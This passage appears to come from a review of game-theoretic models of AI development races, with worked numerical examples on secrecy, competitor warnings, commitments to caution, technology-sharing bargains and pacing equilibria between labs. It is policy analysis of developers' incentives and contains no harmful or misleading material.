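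The comparison between private and public information is more relevant, and its result depends on how much capabilities vary. When they vary widely, secrecy is safer. The most reckless winners under secrecy are states with low capability, and they rarely win because their rival must also be weak. Publicity makes close races dangerous, and those are more common. When capabilities vary less, publicity is at least as safe as secrecy in these examples.

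Public information is also safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins. In the plotted case, it is riskier only when the decisiveness of the race, m, is above 6. At that value, a state whose score is higher by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, two states that know they are close in capability have little to gain from a small sacrifice of safety, so they become more careful, while states that are unsure of their rival's capability adjust less.

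The paper's historical cases support the idea that a visible but narrow lead provokes a rival. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, each side knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. After the launch, he pushed the delayed American programme forward, and the United States launched a satellite about four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret. It had its first weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race.

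A claim to be far ahead can also fail to deter. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if the real numbers had been public. That seems doubtful, because the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it discovered its mistake.

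They also mention the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952 as a demonstration a state might use to deter rivals. If that was its purpose, it didn't work on the Soviet Union, which tested its own device the next year. Their best example of followers giving up is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they were far behind, everyone knew it, and they stayed out of the race. They could also expect access to civilian nuclear technology if they stayed out and retaliation if they didn't, so we can't attribute their restraint only to how far behind they were.

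These results suggest that an AI leader should be open about a wide lead but cautious about publicising a narrow one. The leader could still let outsiders verify its safety. Fudenberg and Koh discuss an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation such as METR that follows a company's internal research. In principle, an evaluator could confirm that safety work is going ahead without publishing how capable the newest system is.

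More transparency could also delay a decision to stop. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a model in which firms that somewhat trust each other may stop racing early. If each firm can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping, and then neither stops. If detection is faster still, the problem goes away, because a firm then loses little by stopping first.

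### Warnings from a competitor

A leader can also try to deter a follower by persuading it that AI is more dangerous than it had believed. In Currie's main example, if the leader could convince the follower that each unit of pace adds 2% to the risk instead of 1%, the leader could slow from a pace of 140 to 41, almost exactly the social optimum. The leader's expected utility would rise from 4.9 to 6.7. This gives the leader a strong incentive to exaggerate, which a sensible follower will take into account.

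*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) models two laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, laboratories that fear losing their place in the race can get stuck with thresholds for action that are too high, so even compelling warnings don't lead to joint safety work. A laboratory that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning seem more severe can also undermine trust in the evidence it shares.

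Suppose a follower thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of system is dangerous. The leader's tests always detect danger, but they also give a false alarm for 10% of safe systems. If the follower trusts the leader, a warning raises its estimate to 71%. If the follower thinks there is an even chance that the leader would have issued the warning whatever the tests showed, its estimate rises only to 31%. If the follower then runs its own equally accurate test and also finds danger, its estimate rises to 82%.

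Similarly, in the early-warning model, a warning is most credible to a rival that is nearly able to check the evidence itself. A follower that is far behind may have no comparable system to test. The leader could give it access to the dangerous system, but this might help the follower catch up. So the leader with the largest lead may have the most trouble getting its warnings believed, even though it is in the best position to deter by other means.

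An actual accident would be harder to dismiss as manipulation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone that AI is dangerous, and concludes that it probably wouldn't slow the race by itself. If the winner takes everything, each developer still has a strong reason to try to win. The accident could even speed up the race if each developer believes that its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. A developer that thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance expects winning to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that reduction matters more the worse it expects a catastrophe to be. A warning shot would help only if it were severe enough to change the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for harm or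 to require the winner to share its profits.

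## How rivals respond when one developer commits to caution

A developer that commits to going slower makes the race easier for its rival to win, but it also gives the rival less reason to hurry. In the one-choice models described earlier, a follower overtakes any leader that slows down too much. Other models let the rival adjust its speed gradually, and in some of them the rival slows down too.

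### Why a rival might slow down as well

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

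A small example with the same ingredients shows how this can happen, although its formulas and numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose there are two firms, and each reaches AGI at a rate of s per year, where s is the share of its resources that it spends on speed. The risk that its AGI causes a catastrophe is p(s) = 0.6s. A safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a catastrophe is worth −10 to both, and the firms discount the future by 10% a year. If the rival's share is t, the firm's expected payoff is

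U = [s × v(s) − t × 10p(t)] / (0.1 + s + t), where v(s) = 10 − 20p(s).

Here v(s) is the expected value of winning, and 10p(t) is the expected harm if the rival wins. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero shows that the firm's best choice satisfies

d[s × v(s)]/ds = U.

A firm chooses its speed, s, by weighing the gain from going slightly faster against the value of still being in the race, some of which it gives up by ending the race sooner. The gain from extra speed falls as s rises because a faster firm is less safe. If the rival commits to caution, being in the race is worth more to the firm because the rival is less likely to win soon or cause a catastrophe. The firm therefore chooses a lower s.

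| Committed firm's share on speed | Rival's best share | Committed firm's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Committed firm's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (no commitment) | 35% | 50% | 21% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 32% | 44% | 17% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 30% | 40% | 16% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 26% | 28% | 13% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 0% | 21% | 0% | 12% | −0.8 | 5.1 |

When one firm promises caution, its rival slows down too, and a bigger promise slows the rival more. But the firm itself benefits only from a modest promise. If it cuts its share from 35% to 25%, it gains slightly. At 20% that gain disappears, and the added safety from deeper cuts mostly benefits the rival. The rival always gains more than the firm that made the promise, so each would prefer the other to commit first.

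The promise also has to be binding. Once the rival has slowed to 32%, the firm's best response is about 34%, so it would want to break its promise to stay at 25%.

### Racing for an AGI that isn't worth having

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that gets there only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms still race above that level, even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

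The example behaves like this if AGI is more dangerous. Suppose the risk is 40% even for a firm that spends nothing on speed, so that p(s) = 0.4 + 0.6s. AGI then has a positive expected value for the winner only if the risk is below 50%. If every firm has the same resources, the equilibrium is:

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe | Value of winning | Value if a rival wins |
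|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 44% | 1.2 | – |
| 2 | 16% | 49.7% | 0.1 | −5.0 |
| 3 | 22% | 53% | −0.6 | −5.3 |
| 10 | 30% | 58% | −1.6 | −5.8 |

With three firms, winning is worth −0.6, but having a rival win is worth −5.3. A firm that left the race would face almost the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model and calls the range where it holds the "suicide region". It presents this as a challenge to the idea that developers will hold back if the shared catastrophe is bad enough.

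Committing to caution is worth more when the risk is higher, because a firm has less to lose by giving up the lead. With two firms and the higher risk, a firm's payoff is −1.70 if it quits altogether and −1.87 if it stays. When it quits, its rival cuts spending on speed from 16% to 6%, so AGI arrives much later and is somewhat safer. In the first example, quitting reduced the firm's payoff from 1.6 to −0.8. So a firm that is pessimistic about AI has a selfish reason to commit to caution, while a more optimistic one would mostly be helping its rival.

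Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms can do more safety work alongside their capability work. Restricting their access to computing power could then make AGI less safe.

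According to UChicago Harris, a government project that gives priority to safety could lead private competitors to be more careful, although it adds another developer to the race. It would serve the same purpose as a firm committed to caution, without needing to make a profit. This depends on the government staying cautious when it is about to lose, which is doubtful if it fears a foreign rival.

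### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory has much less effect on the others. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period". This period starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory's expected payoff is

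chance that no laboratory causes a catastrophe × discount for time × (stake + prize × chance of winning it).

Every laboratory gets the stake if there is no catastrophe, but only one gets the prize, which is three times the stake in the baseline. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival by about 2.5.

A delay gives safety research more time, which usually lowers the danger in this model. In a race, each laboratory accepts another month of delay only if delaying at the same rate everywhere would lower the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

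Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly risks. N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of the laboratories' total possible gains (0.5). With three laboratories, the threshold is about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from impatience and 0.5 from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

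Under a shared rule that maximises their joint payoff, the laboratories would accept a month's delay for a risk reduction of just 0.25%, because slowing down together doesn't change anyone's odds of winning the race. This rule, mentioned earlier, stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. The laboratories spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%, or to about 4% if they also raise their safety share from 5% to 25%.

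If only one laboratory slows down, Gan finds:

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one laboratory slows | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A laboratory that adopts the coordinated pace alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring. Most of this reduction comes from the laboratory's own slowdown rather than from its rivals' response. Gan assumes that each laboratory produces a third of the danger, so the one that slows down removes nearly all of its share. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response accounts for only 4 of the 18 percentage points by which the risk fell.

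The restrained laboratory also becomes very unlikely to win the race. It arrives after 69 months and its rivals after about 20, so by Gan's formula its chance of the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. Slowing to 10% would leave it about as well off as before, because the lower risk would offset its lower chance of winning. If all three followed the common rule, each would be more than three times as well off as in the race, but none could rely on the others to follow it voluntarily.

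Rivals respond so little because a safer competitor gives them no direct reason to be careful. In Gan's formula, the chance that the restrained laboratory causes no catastrophe multiplies its rivals' payoffs whatever they do, so it cancels out when they choose their speed. Its restraint affects them only by improving their odds of winning the prize. If P is the prize, B is the stake and q is a rival's chance of winning, the proportional gain from arriving a month earlier, apart from discounting, is

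κ × P × q(1 − q) / (Pq + B).

A higher q affects this in two ways. The odds of a laboratory with a one-in-three chance become more sensitive to a head start as its chance approaches one half, because q(1 − q) rises. But the laboratory also expects to gain more if everyone survives, which raises Pq + B and makes it more reluctant to take risks. Differentiating at q = 1/N shows that the laboratory slows down only if

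P/B > N(N − 2).

With two laboratories, a little restraint by one always slows the other down, because each already has an even chance of winning. With three, a little restraint slows the rivals only if the prize is more than three times the stake, and with four, only if it is more than eight times the stake. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly at the boundary for three laboratories, so a little restraint has almost no effect on the rivals. A lot of restraint slows them down, because their chances of winning rise almost to one half.

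Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend 50% of their computing power on research, and took the 75% risk from another group's scenario. The percentages are only as reliable as those two assumptions. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest strength leads racing laboratories to spend 50% on research. The cancellation holds more generally, but it depends on how the payoffs combine. In the two-firm example above, the first AGI ends the race, so a safer rival increases the value of waiting.

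### What caution costs, and who pays for a catastrophe

A firm in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can become safer only by spending less on speed, but real developers also have customers. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models a single laboratory that can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not delay any capability. In the baseline, doing so early in the takeoff period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is within a percentage point of the result under the best tested rule that also slows capability research.

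A leader could therefore invest in safety to deter a follower without falling behind, at least while it can afford to serve fewer customers. But if every laboratory becomes safer, they may all race faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that all three racing laboratories give to safety from 5% to 25%, they increase their research share from 50% to 75%, the maximum, by taking computing power from customers. If safety research instead becomes more productive, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

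The benefit of restraint also depends on whose AI can cause the catastrophe. In Gan's model, any laboratory's AI can. If only the two faster laboratories' AI could, and they still slowed to 35%, one laboratory's restraint would lower the risk only from 75% to about 71%. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a trailing firm adds no danger, the leader can pause until the follower catches up, but loses its head start. Once the firms are level, they both pause unless AI is too far ahead of what is safe, in which case they both race.

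A developer has more reason to pause if its AI could cause a catastrophe even when it loses the race. According to the LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, mutual pausing can then be the only equilibrium over a wide range of risks. Suppose each of two AIs has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the developers are equally likely to win, and the payoffs are 1 for winning safely, 0.5 for losing safely and 0 for a catastrophe. If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, racing against a rival that also races is worth 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, while pausing is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If both AIs can cause one, racing is worth only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.03, so the developer would pause even though its rival races.

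*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) makes an assumption that works against shared restraint. Each of two firms can deploy its AI now or test it and wait. Deployment reveals whether the AI is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does more harm. A firm that deploys an unsafe AI is liable for part of the damage. A firm that waits can learn from its rival's experience, because similar systems tend to have similar flaws. The firm that deploys first gains a larger market share.

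One firm's promise to wait can make the other deploy. Suppose both firms' AIs share a dangerous flaw with a probability of 20%, and deploying a flawed one costs a firm 45. A safe product earns 10 in each of two periods, and a firm that deploys first keeps 60% of the market in the second period. If one firm commits to waiting, the other expects to lose 1 by deploying in the first period (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 45) and to earn 4.8 in the second, for a total of 3.8. If testing reveals nothing, waiting would be worth zero because neither firm would risk deploying later, so the uncommitted firm goes first. The cautious firm then expects to earn 3.2 in the second period without having taken any risk.

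If testing is perfect, both firms can wait, find out whether the product is safe and split the market, which is worth 4 to each. In this case, one firm's promise to wait leads the other to wait as well. Choi and colleagues find something similar in their more general model. When tests reveal more than a rival's deployment would, a firm is more willing to deploy early if its rival does. Both firms may then rush because of what the paper calls fear of missing out, even though both could have waited. A credible promise to wait could prevent this kind of race.

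In this model, for a given first-mover advantage, competition makes firms deploy earlier than would maximise their joint profits if a flaw is fairly unlikely, and later if it is more likely. At still higher risks, nobody deploys in the first period, with or without competition. Premature deployment is more likely when the first-mover advantage is stronger or the two AIs are more similar. The model is a better guide to faulty products than to existential risk, because waiting to learn from a rival's disaster doesn't protect a firm that would not survive it, and nobody can withdraw an AI that has already escaped control.

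### Sharing technology in return for restraint

In Currie's model, a leader with a wide enough lead can go at the socially optimal pace and still win. If the lead is narrower, it can discourage the follower by making its own AI safer or by offering something else in return for giving up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology while they renounce nuclear weapons.

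In the model, two states can do research in each period at a cost of 1. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Every discovery is useful and may also be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Under the bargain, the follower stops research, and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one that isn't the breakthrough, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower resumes research, the bargain ends for good and they race.

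Both states can gain if the leader shares its technology and the follower stops doing research. The follower gets a growing stock of technology for free, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and there are fewer accidents because only the leader is doing research. The follower also avoids the accidents the leader had while testing the shared technology.

Paying the follower to stay out of the race would work less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader paid year by year, it would stop once the follower was too far behind to catch up. The follower can foresee this, so it would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at the start, the follower could take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology avoids both problems because it keeps the follower close enough to threaten to return to the race.

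Whether the leader and follower can reach a deal depends on the gap between them. If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a follower far enough behind gives up without being offered anything, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. If ordinary discoveries are more valuable, the follower keeps doing research even when it has no hope of winning. It might then stop only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which they call the Goldilocks effect.

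In one worked example, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough. Winning is worth 1 in every later period and losing is worth −4. A deal is possible only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather not share its discoveries.

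Under the paper's payoffs, neither side stops voluntarily when the gap is very large. A discovery that both states have is worth 0.45 to each of them in every later period, or about 8.6 in total after discounting. A period of research therefore brings a distant follower about 3.4 on average, compared with a cost of 1.25 including the harm to itself from accidents, so it continues even though it will lose. The leader gains about 8.6 by not sharing a discovery. This ends the bargain, but a follower that can't win would do only about 6.4 worth of harm to the leader by resuming research. The leader therefore breaks the bargain unless it seriously fears being overtaken.

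Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach, because a leader with more to lose will share its technology even when it is further ahead. In a simple race, by contrast, a bigger difference between winning and losing makes developers more reckless.

Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, and suggest that some small-scale cheating might even help by making followers more willing to join. Their main example is again the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so, although some of the others relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection.

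The bargain would be harder to apply to AI if the technology the leader shared also helped the follower build the system it had promised not to. The leader would also have to judge how much to share, which requires some measure of the gap between them. Stafford and Trager suggest releasing all research up to a certain date, or particular milestones on a schedule. A fixed delay would be easy to check, but if research sped up, a one-year delay would leave the follower increasingly far behind, and the leader would have less reason to keep sharing.

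## Deterrence as the race unfolds

In Currie's models, each developer chooses once and cannot change that choice later. Real developers can watch each other and change speed, so a leader that slows down has to consider what the follower will do when it catches up. This makes it harder for the leader to win by discouraging its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no lead is large enough to make the follower quit, and a large lead makes the leader less willing to slow down.

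### Two firms and a safety threshold

In this model, two firms each pick a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. If we measure time in years, a lead of 1 is the progress a firm makes in a year at full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. (In Currie's model, g was the growth that AI brings.)

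The danger depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or yearly rate of disaster, can be constant above the threshold or grow with the distance from it. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing AI stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

A firm with capability A earns profits at a rate of e^(αA − βB), where B is its rival's capability. The parameter α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of r.

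These assumptions explain why the follower never quits. Its progress raises its profits, costs it nothing and adds no danger as long as it stays behind. If research cost a fixed amount each year, a distant follower might well stop, as in the patent-race models discussed earlier. With α = 0.3, a firm ten years behind earns only 5% of what it would earn if level with the same leader, so another year of progress would bring in very little.

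Fudenberg and Koh focus on two equilibria. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader advances to a distance of its choosing above the threshold and then pauses. If the threshold reaches the leader before the follower does, the leader moves forward with it at speed g. Once the firms are level, they wait for the threshold if it is close enough and then follow it together. If it is too far behind, they both race.

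The pacing equilibrium therefore deters the follower from overtaking but not from catching up. When the firms are level at the threshold, a firm that tried to break away would make AI dangerous for both and gain no lead, because its rival would immediately match its speed.

### How much danger restraint requires

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the two firms are level at the threshold. If both follow it, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard. As multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, the two options are worth

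- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace, and
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

Pacing is at least as good if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra growth that the firms get by racing. For example, with α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both pace, so pacing is worthwhile only if the hazard is at least 0.05 a year. If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

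A firm needs a stronger reason to slow down when its rival will race regardless. If the firm moves at the threshold's speed instead of racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 15% a year, so it holds back only if the hazard is above 15%. When both firms slow down together, each gets back most of what it gives up because its rival also makes less progress.

When the hazard is below 5%, the firms race. Between 5% and 15%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 15%, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

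One case in the middle region has a hazard of 10% and a leader that is at the threshold and one year ahead. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the follower catches up after two years. Slowing down is worth 8.4 times the leader's current yearly profit if the follower then paces too, but only 6.1 times if the follower keeps racing and the leader must resume racing without its lead. Racing from the beginning is worth 6.7 times. The leader therefore slows down only if it expects the follower to pace after catching up. Relative to its own current profit, the follower would gain even more than the leader, since pacing is worth 13.2 times that profit and racing 6.7 times, but it can't promise in advance to stop racing.

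Firms can also support restraint by threatening to race later. Fudenberg and Koh show this for a wider range of profit functions, using a grim trigger, under which both firms pace until one departs from the agreed path, and both then race forever. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat is credible because a firm facing a racing rival wants to race too. The threat then sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing at every point along the path.

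The result for low hazards is less general. Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot pace forever if their choices depend only on current capabilities and safety. The paper also proves that they must race even when they can respond to the whole history of the race, but this proof assumes that they discount the future heavily. With the α and β used here, a firm would have to value profits a year away at less than 30% of today's.

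Cooperation between the firms can also be unsafe. In the middle region, if r + λ is less than α, there is also an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing past each other, one waiting while the other races. Our example with a 10% hazard meets this condition, since 0.15 + 0.10 is less than 0.30. The proof implies that each firm would get more than 20 times its current profit, compared with 10 times from pacing. But the two capabilities together would rise by 1 a year, so the more capable firm would be above the threshold except at moments when the two were level, and a disaster would be certain eventually. The firms would accept this because their profits grow so quickly in the meantime, and because the model doesn't count harm to anyone else.

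Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% to 2% and from 15% to 6%, and a hazard of 10% is then enough to rule out the racing equilibrium. Safety research can reduce the danger in a race without making the follower give up. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the racing equilibrium can still exist however close g is to 1. When g is close to 1, racing firms get ahead of safety only slowly, so racing is also less dangerous. The firms in the model have no control over g, so we can't use the model to work out how much a leader would choose to spend on raising it.

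### Why a large lead is hard to give up

The leader is worse off while it waits for the follower to catch up. With a hazard of 10%, slowing down spares the leader a danger of 10% a year, but it gives up growth of 15% a year. It recovers this loss only after the follower has caught up and slowed down. That takes two years if the lead is one year, and eight years if the lead is four. Waiting is worthwhile only if the lead is less than about 2.7 years.

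The formulas for a constant hazard give:

| Hazard above the threshold (per year) | Equilibria | Largest lead a leader at the threshold will give up | Longest wait for safety that level firms will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Racing only | – | – |
| 6% | Racing and pacing | 0.5 years of progress | 0.9 years |
| 10% | Racing and pacing | 2.7 years of progress | 3.2 years |
| 14% | Racing and pacing | 7.4 years of progress | 4.4 years |
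| 20% | Pacing only | Any | 5.2 years |

(The last two columns describe the pacing equilibrium.)

Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that in this equilibrium, widening the gap never makes a leader that wants to race want to stop instead. A very high hazard removes the problem for a leader at the threshold because the benefit of slowing down then immediately outweighs the loss.

The last column shows that restraint also has to begin early. If the firms are level but above the threshold, they remain in danger while they wait for safety to catch up. With a hazard of 10%, they pause if catching up takes up to 3.2 years. If it would take longer, they both race forever. The danger then never goes away, and a disaster occurs after ten years on average.

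If the hazard grows with the distance, a leader already above the threshold may race a little further before it pauses. It accepts some extra danger for higher profits while it waits.

### Progress that rivals see too late

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. In another version of the model, a firm keeps each new system internal for a fixed period, L. Its rival sees the system only when the firm deploys it, which is also when the system begins to earn profits and create danger.

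A firm can then race in secret while its rival keeps to the agreed pace. By the time the rival notices and starts to race, the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can't go faster than the cheating firm, so it never closes the gap.

With a hazard of 10% and the other values as before, secretly racing is worth 20 − 13.3e^(−0.05L) times current profits, leaving out profits already fixed when the firm decides to cheat. Pacing is worth 10, so cheating is more profitable if the lag L is longer than about 5.8 years. That threshold falls to one year at a hazard of 6% and to six months at 5.5%. A lag of a few months would therefore make cheating profitable only where the danger was barely high enough to support pacing. Above a hazard of 15%, no lag breaks the agreement, because a firm would not want to race even against a rival that never responded.

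These numbers are invented, but they illustrate when the outside evaluators discussed earlier would help most. If an evaluator reports on a company's internal systems, the lag gets shorter and cheating brings a smaller lead. A company may want to accept such an evaluator, since it gains if its rival can safely hold back.

AI systems can probably be dangerous before a company deploys them to the public. Fudenberg and Koh themselves cite a METR assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If internal systems can cause a disaster, secret racing is less attractive than the model suggests, because the danger comes before the profits. But a firm that keeps to the agreement is also exposed to a danger it can't see.

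### A follower that uses technology it doesn't understand

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a follower can cause a disaster while it is still behind.

Two states compete to be the first to successfully use a technology such as an AI weapon. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge and has some chance of reaching the next level in each period. A state at the highest level can use the technology safely and win. A state below that level can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at the middle level can also deploy a weaker version, which is safer because the state understands it better. A deployment can succeed, cause a disaster for both states, or fail without consequences, in which case the race continues.

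Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 and losing is worth −e, where e is enmity, defined in terms of utility as in Armstrong's model. Suppose a follower is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys what it has now, it wins with a probability of p and causes a disaster with a probability of d. A win saves it from a loss of e, while a disaster is worse than losing by 1 − e. It therefore deploys if

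p × e > d × (1 − e).

One of the paper's figures uses a disaster risk of 11% for the most powerful version a state can build and 1% for a weaker one. If a basic version fails without consequences 86% of the time, a follower at the lowest level has a 3% chance of winning with each attempt and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. Under the condition, it will try anyway if enmity is above 0.79. It accepts these odds because a disaster is only a little worse for it than the defeat it expects.

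In the full model, the follower might catch up if it waits, and the leader might cause a disaster. With a 1% chance of progress in each period, the switching point is still an enmity of about 0.79. If enmity is 0.5, the follower waits, and the race has about a 7% chance of ending in disaster whether one state is behind or both are at the middle level. If enmity is 0.9, the chance is still about 7% when both are at the middle level, but 41% when one is behind. A hostile follower becomes less dangerous as it closes the gap, because once it catches up it can use the same basic version with a 1% risk instead of 11%.

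When enmity is moderate, closing the gap can raise the risk. Another of the paper's examples uses an enmity of 0.3. If the most powerful version has a 21% disaster risk, neither state deploys anything while one of them is behind. The leader waits because it will probably reach the safe version first, and the follower prefers defeat to such a large risk. If the follower catches up, both deploy the weaker version, because either could now win. By the paper's formulas, the overall chance of disaster then rises from about 4% to 9%.

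A follower whose technology has almost no chance of success also waits, even when enmity is high. The most dangerous follower is therefore one that hates to lose and has technology that might work but isn't yet safe. A leader can make such a follower harmless by getting so far ahead that the follower's technology is useless against its own. A smaller increase in the lead may only make the follower more desperate.

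Safety research can also raise the overall risk of disaster. In the example with an enmity of 0.3, suppose researchers cut the disaster risk of the most powerful versions from 21% to 16%. Both states now deploy them at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4% to 17%. A leader that tries to deter by investing in safety could therefore make the race more dangerous if the follower can use the results. The paper suggests that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk by a lot, or focus on making weaker versions safer so that states choose those. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying their most powerful versions, in which case making them safer does reduce the overall risk.

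Followers in this model can wait without penalty, but they can't leave the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe expect that if a follower could give up, effort and corner-cutting would peak around the point where it was about to do so, but they leave this for future work. If they are right, a leader trying to push its rival out would have to get through the most dangerous part of the race before deterrence began to work.

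### A catastrophe too large to matter

In both of these models, a developer becomes more cautious if a disaster is likely enough or bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that once a race for AGI is under way, the size of the disaster makes no difference.

Two developers can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the race. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment, S the probability that the AGI is safe and H the harm that a catastrophe would do to each developer. If the winner takes everything, a developer gets

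- SV − (1 − S)H − I if it deploys first, and
- −(1 − S)H if its rival deploys first.

The harm, H, appears in both lines, so it cancels when the developer compares them. Deploying first is better whenever SV is larger than I.

Suppose S is 80%, V is 20, I is 8 and H is 100. Deploying first is worth −12, and letting the rival go first is worth −20. The developer therefore deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI didn't exist. If H rises to 1,000, the values become −192 and −200, which still differ by 8.

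Deployment has a positive expected value only if V is at least 35 when H is 100, or at least 260 when H is 1,000. But a developer will deploy once V reaches 10 if it fears its rival. The "suicide region" is the range from 10 to the V at which deployment becomes worthwhile. It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the upper threshold rises while the lower one stays at 10.

The cancellation requires the developer to be certain that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. Let q be the probability that the rival would deploy. Waiting then costs the developer only q(1 − S)H, and it deploys if

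SV − I > (1 − q)(1 − S)H.

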